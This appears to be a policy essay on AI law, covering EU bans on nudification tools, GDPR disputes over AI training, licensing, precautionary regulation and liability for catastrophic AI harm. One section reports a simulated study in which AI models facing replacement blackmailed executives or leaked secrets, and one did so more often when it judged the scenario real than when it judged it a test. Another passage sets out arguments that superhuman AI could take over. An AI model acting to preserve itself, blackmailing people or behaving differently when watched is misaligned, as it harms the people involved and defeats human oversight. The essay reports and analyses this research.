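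Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which use AI to make intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers only AI systems, so it does not apply to someone who makes a fake by hand in an ordinary image editor. A separate 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise the publication of harmful sexual fakes, however they were made.

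These laws count against the submission's claim about deepfakes, because each fills a gap left by the remedies the submission lists, but they count much less against its general method. The American offence depends on the harm, and covers real photographs as well as fakes made with any software. The European ban does single out AI, but it targets a tool that, like the throwing star, has hardly any lawful use. Raposo, who criticises much of the AI Act, wrote on Verfassungsblog that the ban closes a real gap, and wished the rest of the Omnibus had also started from specific, demonstrable problems. *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse* (Barczentewicz, 2026) mentions the ban without objecting to it.

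The submission's test for new rules needs a change, though. Sexual forgery was not a new kind of harm, and existing law covered it on paper, so a literal reading of the test would have ruled out both laws. The two laws pass only if the test also treats a harm as outside existing law when victims cannot use their remedies in practice. That reading would allow many other rules too. For example, discrimination law protects a job applicant rejected by a biased model, but she has no reason to invoke it if she never learns what happened. Supporters of the AI Act's documentation and logging duties could say that those duties address this kind of problem.

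Narrow laws also have drawbacks. Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that the Take It Down Act's short deadline would push platforms to delete lawful material. The *Betamax* reasoning remains relevant to general image generators, which have many lawful uses even though some people use them to make sexual fakes.

### When existing law is the obstacle

When the European Parliament adopted the AI Act in March 2024, Barczentewicz said in an ICLE statement that it did not address the main legal obstacles facing European developers. He described these as the risk that "myopic enforcers" would apply privacy and copyright law disproportionately. He complained that legislators had given up the chance to settle the matter on the false ground that existing laws were clear enough. Nine months earlier, he and his co-authors had told the US government that the lack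 of a federal AI law did not prevent accountability, so long as the legal system could evolve.

The two statements concern different legal systems, and European privacy law may be broader and vaguer than American personal injury law. But together they suggest that existing law is adequate for protecting victims but not for developers who have to obey it. They also weaken the contrast between AI-specific rules and general law, because general law can cause the same uncertainty that critics blame on the AI Act.

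Copyright is one example. A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works for "text and data mining" unless the owners have reserved their rights, but it predates ChatGPT. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the text and data mining exception did not cover such memorisation.

Barczentewicz has written much more about data protection, including a dispute over Meta's training data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or "legitimate interest". To rely on legitimate interest, according to Euronews (2024), a company must identify its interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interest must not override people's fundamental rights.

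Meta planned to start training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts on 27 May 2025. It relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis and let both users and non-users opt out in advance. *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data* describes how regulators and a court responded. The Irish regulator, which leads on Meta in the EU, published a statement that Barczentewicz read as raising no objection. The Hamburg regulator then opened an inquiry, reportedly because people who had posted years earlier could not have expected this use. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta, arguing that it needed consent. The court refused, and Hamburg decided not to act alone but mentioned a coming EU-wide evaluation. Meta could go ahead, though it could not have been sure of this a few days earlier.

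Barczentewicz argued that a consent requirement would amount to a ban on large language models. Developers cannot ask everyone whose data appears on the web, and they cannot yet remove one person's data from a trained model if that person withdraws consent. He thought Hamburg's objection would have made search engines unlawful in 1998, when they were just as unfamiliar. The comparison is limited, because deleting a post eventually removes it from search results but not from a model that has memorised it.

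The GDPR's wording does not fully explain the uncertainty. Arnal, in *AI at Risk in the EU*, points out that the United Kingdom has broadly the same law and quickly decided that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. In the EU, the Irish regulator had first asked for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of national regulators. The EDPB (2024) noted that the GDPR does not rank one legal basis above another. It gave national authorities general considerations for judging whether a developer could use legitimate interest, but left them to decide case by case. Feiler, in *EDPB Opinion on the Processing of Personal Data*, writes that authorities that find a violation can go as far as ordering a company to erase the dataset or the model itself.

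A developer could therefore adopt every safeguard in the opinion and still lose the model. In *The EDPB’s AI Opinion Shows the Need for GDPR Enforcement Reform*, Barczentewicz expected this to drive startups away from the EU. Digital-rights advocates feared instead that the opinion's focus on legitimate interest would weaken consent. But EDRi's *The EDPB’s Rorschach Test* also called the opinion ambiguous, comparing it to an inkblot in which everyone sees what they want.

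Stout and colleagues admired the same case-by-case judgement in the common law, but it leaves the first companies uncertain until enough decisions have accumulated. Barczentewicz objects to leaving the decisions to regulators responsible only for privacy, who he thinks have little reason to count the benefits people lose when a product never appears. He suggested "safe harbours" (published conditions under which a regulator promises not to act) and proposed that privacy authorities might have to bring their cases before ordinary courts. At first he considered the GDPR's text flexible enough, but in *GDPR reform* he concluded that both the rules and their enforcement probably had to change.

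The regulators do not accept that they are hostile to AI. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, said the board wanted to support responsible innovation by ensuring that companies protect personal data. At a board meeting in November 2024, described in Barczentewicz's *Should the GDPR Prohibit AI?* (2024), privacy groups argued that people can extract personal data from models with the right prompts, and that companies profiting from AI should bear the cost of respecting people's rights. Barczentewicz replied that a model can guess the sex and likely age of a "John Smith" from his name and job without having stored anything about him. He wrote that the GDPR would become a "law of everything" if a few memorised facts were enough to bring a whole model under it. This objection resembles the submission's complaint about overaggregation.

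Nobody in this dispute has measured how much European AI development the GDPR prevents. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus on Data* (2026) reports legal uncertainty and fragmented enforcement, but the Forum represents companies that would benefit from looser rules. In a 2026 post on cloud policy, Barczentewicz named chips, memory, power and capital among the binding constraints on advanced AI in Europe, which suggests that data protection is secondary.

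### An AI clause for the GDPR

The European Commission has proposed to settle the question by amending the GDPR. Its draft Article 88c would confirm that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing and operating AI, and would give people an unconditional right to object. Another provision would cover sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that ends up in training sets despite efforts to exclude it. Barczentewicz supported both provisions in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

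Barczentewicz, a critic of AI-specific law, was now asking for an AI-specific clause, and some of his opponents answered with a version of the "law of the horse" argument. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated, Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology could undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality and fragment the law. Barczentewicz could reply that the clause is narrow and settles a question that general law has left open. That reply would be consistent with his method, but defenders of the AI Act justify many of its provisions in the same way.

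According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the regulators found no need for such a clause in their joint opinion of February 2026. A compromise draft in May moved most of Article 88c into the preamble and dropped the unconditional right to object. But on 21 October the member states agreed on a position that includes a new version, Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the new version would let companies process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent, and that this would write into law what many developers already do.

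Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner who founded noyb, called the change "digital expropriation" in the group's statement *AI* (2026). In noyb's reading, the clause would automatically make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, and its references to existing safeguards would add nothing. The group also expects large American companies that have collected personal data for decades to benefit most. Cornelißen's account suggests a smaller change, because the clause refers to the GDPR's ordinary provision on legitimate interest, which requires a company to weigh its interest against people's rights.

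None of this is law yet. The European Parliament is unlikely to settle its position before February 2027, and its members have filed more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Some would delete the AI provisions and others would broaden them.

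## Precaution, advanced AI and the disagreement with safety advocates

Lawsuits require a victim who can go to court after the injury. Some researchers expect advanced AI to cause harm too great for any court to remedy, and want governments to act before it happens. In 2023 Stout and colleagues rejected this kind of precaution, partly because they thought AI was still far too weak to cause such harm.

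### The cost of precaution

Stout and colleagues argued that precautionary regulation would almost certainly stifle AI and sacrifice a "tremendous, but unknowable, good". They cited the economist William Nordhaus, who found that American producers kept only a tiny share of the social returns from new technology between 1948 and 2001, while consumers received most of the rest. If so, when a regulator blocks a useful product, society loses far more than the company loses in profit. They also thought that officials who could not work out the tradeoffs would tend to slow a technology or keep it off the market.

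Nordhaus's reasoning has a counterpart for harm. A company may pay for only a small share of the damage its product does, which leaves it too little reason to be careful. Yet Stout and colleagues set different standards of evidence for benefits and harms. They wanted regulators to give great weight to benefits that nobody could yet describe, but to avoid "thought experiments about speculative harms".

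Their example of precaution gone wrong is Japan's shutdown of its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, electricity prices rose and people used less electricity, including for heating. The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that this caused at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014. The study is good evidence that blocking a technology can kill people. But Japan withdrew power that households already relied on, so the loss was measurable. Delaying a new AI model might also lead to deaths, for example by postponing a medicine, but the study doesn't indicate how many. A shutdown is also a much harsher measure than a duty to test.

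### The premise about AGI

Stout and colleagues considered the misuse of AI for crime or discrimination a realistic concern. But they rejected new regulation based on fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and perform any intellectual task a human can. They argued that existing systems were "essentially just advanced prediction engines", nowhere near AGI, and that nobody was likely to create it accidentally by "plugging a few thousand prediction engines into one another". They called it irresponsible to compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war, and worried that talk of doom would tire the public before real harms emerged. They conceded that progress in AI might, in theory, require them to reconsider.

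The premise is outdated. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both were language models, which Stout and colleagues would have called prediction engines, so a lawmaker can learn little from that label about what such systems can do. AI still cannot do everything a person can, so AGI in the submission's sense has probably not arrived, but it is no longer reasonable to say that nothing comes close.

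A model can also behave dangerously without being AGI. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study for the AI company Anthropic, Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, gave them harmless business goals and let them read and send emails. When the researchers threatened to replace a model, or gave the company a conflicting goal, some models from every developer acted harmfully, for example by blackmailing an executive or leaking secrets. Telling the models not to do such things made the behaviour rarer but did not stop it.

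The scenarios were simulated, so nobody was hurt. The researchers also designed them to leave the models few other options, so the results are weak evidence about products in ordinary use. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often when it stated that the scenario was real than when it stated that the scenario was a test, so good behaviour in a test may not be reassuring either.

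The study poses a problem for the submission that has little to do with AGI. Stout and colleagues advised lawmakers to focus on wrongdoers, but in these scenarios no human told the model to blackmail anyone. They also valued AI's capacity for unexpected discoveries, and objected to a proposed EU rule that would have required a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system learned something its developers had not foreseen. The study shows that unexpected behaviour can include blackmail. However, it does not justify regulating a school's spreadsheet or show that AI could end humanity.

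Barczentewicz does not appear to have published anything on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models since 2023. In *AI hallucinations, EU GDPR, and the importance of cautious optimism*, he returned to the comparison with early search engines and argued that courts should give language models similar room to develop. *The New French Way of AI Policy*, written around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, welcomed signs that France was turning away from over-regulation, but dealt with privacy and competition law. The comparison with search engines suits false statements about people, which a company can try to correct, but is much less useful for irreversible harm.

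### Licensing and raising rivals' costs

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that the country needed an AI regulator with the power to issue licences. Stout and colleagues objected that developers would have to wait for permission before selling code, and perhaps before correcting an error in it. They accepted licensing only for narrow uses, such as military weapons. They also pointed out that licensing could benefit OpenAI.

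Economists call this "raising rivals' costs". A company gains from a burden that falls more heavily on its competitors than on itself. Stout and colleagues imagine a regulation that costs each company $1 million a year. That is $0.10 a unit for a company that sells 10 million units a year, but $10 a unit for a newcomer that sells 100,000. If newcomers must charge $10 more to stay in business, the large company can raise its own price by up to $10 and gain as much as $9.90 on each unit it still sells. If the newcomers give up, it has fewer competitors. Stout and colleagues do not accuse OpenAI of planning this, and acknowledge that it might want regulation in good faith.

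OpenAI has continued to ask for rules. It published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Khan (2026) examines the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

Supporters of regulation reply that lawmakers can exempt small companies. Altman himself had suggested licensing only models above a threshold of capability. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the Center for Data Innovation, its strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. For those developers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of revenue. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations does not depend on revenue, but the European Commission estimates that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros and that only a handful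 of companies make one. Such rules apply mainly to incumbents and exempt most newcomers, so the argument about rivals' costs is weak against SB 53, though it is strong against a universal licence.

The Center warns that a threshold that is too broad burdens harmless models, while one that is too narrow misses dangerous ones. For instance, a threshold based on computing power can miss models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities and far less computing power. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision with California's wording. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers as companies instead, whatever models they build. Regulators would then have less need to measure each model, but the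 rules would not cover a small company with a dangerous one.

### What the safety advocates want

People who fear a catastrophe disagree about the remedy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wrote a 2023 essay for *Time* titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He and Nate Soares set out the full argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if anyone uses present methods to build an AI far more capable than people, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They argue that developers cannot choose a modern AI's goals precisely or check what they are, because they train it on huge amounts of data instead of designing it part by part. In their view, an AI far more capable than people would pursue whatever goals it had and would win any conflict with them, and humanity could not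 learn from the mistake because there would be no second attempt.

They therefore want an international halt. No fine or insurance policy could be enough for someone who accepts every step of their argument. Anthropic's study supports the first step, that developers do not fully control what their models do, but it is not evidence that a more capable model would turn on humanity or that people would be unable to stop it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) also wants to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence, and argues that companies should build other kinds of AI instead.

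The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, makes a more cautious claim. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues explicitly invoke the precautionary principle and see "a strong need for safer, yet still useful, alternatives" to building ever more autonomous agents. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act on goals of its own. Their argument requires only that a catastrophe be plausible, so showing that it is unlikely does not refute the argument.

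Other advocates support narrower duties. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, and it does not require any company to have a licence. In Europe, the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models has a safety and security chapter which, according to the Berlin think tank interface, applies only to providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign the chapter agree to test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and to decide in advance how much risk they will accept.

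Even narrow duties can be vague. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that the duty to report serious incidents depends on one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal that happened a month later. The Institute thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this. Barczentewicz has often made this kind of complaint about EU law.

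Many safety advocates share Barczentewicz's doubts about treating all AI alike. In the *Time* essay, Yudkowsky was willing to exempt AI trained only to solve problems in biology. Some of the researchers who introduced the term "frontier AI" in a 2023 white paper explained in *Lawfare* that they meant only models whose abilities could "severely threaten public safety and global security". Some people who want more regulation, however, do not share the fear of AGI. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that talk of superintelligence gets too much attention when existing models already need urgent governance.

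### When liability is not enough

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell proposed a test that both camps could use. He named four factors that matter when lawmakers choose between liability and regulation. Liability works better if companies know more than the regulator about the risks and how to reduce them. It also works better if regulation would be expensive to run, since courts have to act only when someone is hurt. Regulation works better if a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or if it would probably escape a lawsuit.

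| Shavell's question | A school's admissions software | A frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Usually the school or its supplier | Usually the developer, though government testers are learning |
| Could the company pay for the worst harm? | Usually | Not for a catastrophe |
| Might it escape a lawsuit? | Yes, if applicants never learn why they were rejected | Yes, if nobody can trace the harm to the model |
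| Is regulation expensive to run? | Yes, because there are many schools | Less so, because there are few developers |

A firm's inability to pay for the harm it causes makes the biggest difference. Suppose a firm worth €1 billion has a model with a 0.1% chance of causing €100 billion in harm, and a precaution costing €20 million would remove the risk. The expected harm is €100 million, so society would gain from the precaution. But the firm cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability is 0.1% of €1 billion, or €1 million, and it declines to spend €20 million to avoid that. Strict liability, which Stout and colleagues were willing to consider, would not change the firm's decision, because it removes the need to prove carelessness but leaves the firm unable to pay for the full harm.

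The largest AI developers are worth far more than €1 billion, so in practice the problem arises only in larger disasters. The example also assumes that everyone knows which precaution works. For advanced AI, often nobody does, and a regulator that orders the wrong one wastes money without making anyone safer. Shavell's test therefore more clearly supports duties to test models and disclose the results than detailed technical requirements. Disclosure also helps because the regulator knows less than developers do. For the same reason, the EU lets an independent scientific panel alert the Commission's AI Office to risks, as the Future of Life Institute's newsletter notes.

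### Gabriel Weil's answer

The American law professor Gabriel Weil thinks liability can do much more. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes strict liability for harm from advanced AI, and punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been far worse. The punitive damages would make a company pay for the risk it took after the smaller accident, because it might not have the money after a catastrophe.

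In the example, the firm ignores €99 million of the €100 million in expected harm. Suppose the same flaw also has a 20% chance of causing a small accident first. A court could then add €495 million in punitive damages to the compensation for that accident, because 20% of €495 million is €99 million. The firm can afford that, and the prospect of paying it makes the €20 million precaution worth buying. But if the chance of a small accident is only 1%, the damages would have to be €9.9 billion, which the firm again could not afford.

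Weil would therefore also require developers to carry insurance. In the example, the policy would have to cover at least €20 billion, because 0.1% of that sum equals the cost of the precaution. With a smaller policy, the precaution would save the firm less in premiums than it costs. Insurers may refuse to cover so much, and they must be able to tell whether the firm took the precaution. A duty to buy insurance before releasing a model is also ex ante regulation, although it leaves the choice of precautions to people with money at stake. Weil's proposal is closer to Barczentewicz's approach than a licence would be, but Weil takes seriously the kind of risk that the 2023 submission dismissed.

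Weil's system also requires courts to hear about the small accidents, so incident reporting would help it work. Courts in the United States judge negligence by what a reasonable company would have done, so the safety frameworks that SB 53 makes companies publish could also serve as evidence.

Europe is still arguing about who should pay when AI causes harm. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove their case. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents have renewed calls for such a law, including for harm during testing. A separate directive on defective products, which explicitly covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It would help a patient injured by faulty medical software, but is poorly suited to damage caused by a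 developer's unreleased model.

### Waiting to learn more

Eric Fruits, Ben Sperry and Kristian Stout, colleagues of Barczentewicz at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), have since argued for delay in terms of "option value", the benefit of postponing a costly, hard-to-reverse decision until more is known. Their argument appears in *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, which ICLE sent to the White House in October 2025 and in which Barczentewicz did not take part. The accompanying press release, *ICLE Scholars Argue Federal Preemption Key to AI Innovation* (2025), lists the three as authors. The three recommend "strategic forbearance", under which the government would apply existing law, watch how people use AI, and write specific rules once it has evidence.

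Safety advocates also reply with an argument about option value. Early action may keep more choices open, they argue, because a government can repeal a bad rule but cannot reverse a catastrophe. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, attributes the appeal of precaution to the same concern about risks that may be irreversible. It also warns that strict rules could push development into countries with less oversight, in which case an early rule would add little safety.

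A simplified calculation includes both kinds of option value. Let *q* be the chance of an irreversible disaster while the government waits, and *L* the resulting loss. Let *c* be the cost of imposing a rule during the same period, *r* the chance that the rule proves to be a mistake, and *K* the further cost if legislators then fail to repeal it. If the rule would prevent the disaster, waiting is better when

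*q* × *L* < *c* + *r* × *K*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is €1 trillion, *c* is €1 billion, *r* is 50% and *K* is €4 billion. The right-hand side is then €3 billion, so the government should wait only if the chance of disaster is below 0.3%. If the rule expires automatically, *K* falls to roughly zero and the limit drops to 0.1%. Fruits, Sperry and Stout recommend expiry dates for AI rules. This is sensible, but it weakens their case for waiting, because a rule that expires is easier to reverse.

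Their model is a 2004 American law on commercial spaceflight. It barred the Federal Aviation Administration from setting safety rules for the people on board unless a serious incident occurred, so that companies could first gain experience. The authors credit it with helping a thriving industry grow. But passengers had to accept the risks in writing, and the agency kept its power to license launches and protect the public on the ground. Most people whom an AI disaster would hurt are like the public on the ground. The bar was also due to end in 2012, but Congress has repeatedly extended it, most recently to 2028, so waiting for evidence can last much longer than planned.

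The authors also want Congress to override state laws on the design, development and training of AI models. They argue that conflicting state laws burden small companies, but such a broad override could displace much of SB 53 before anyone knows whether the law works.
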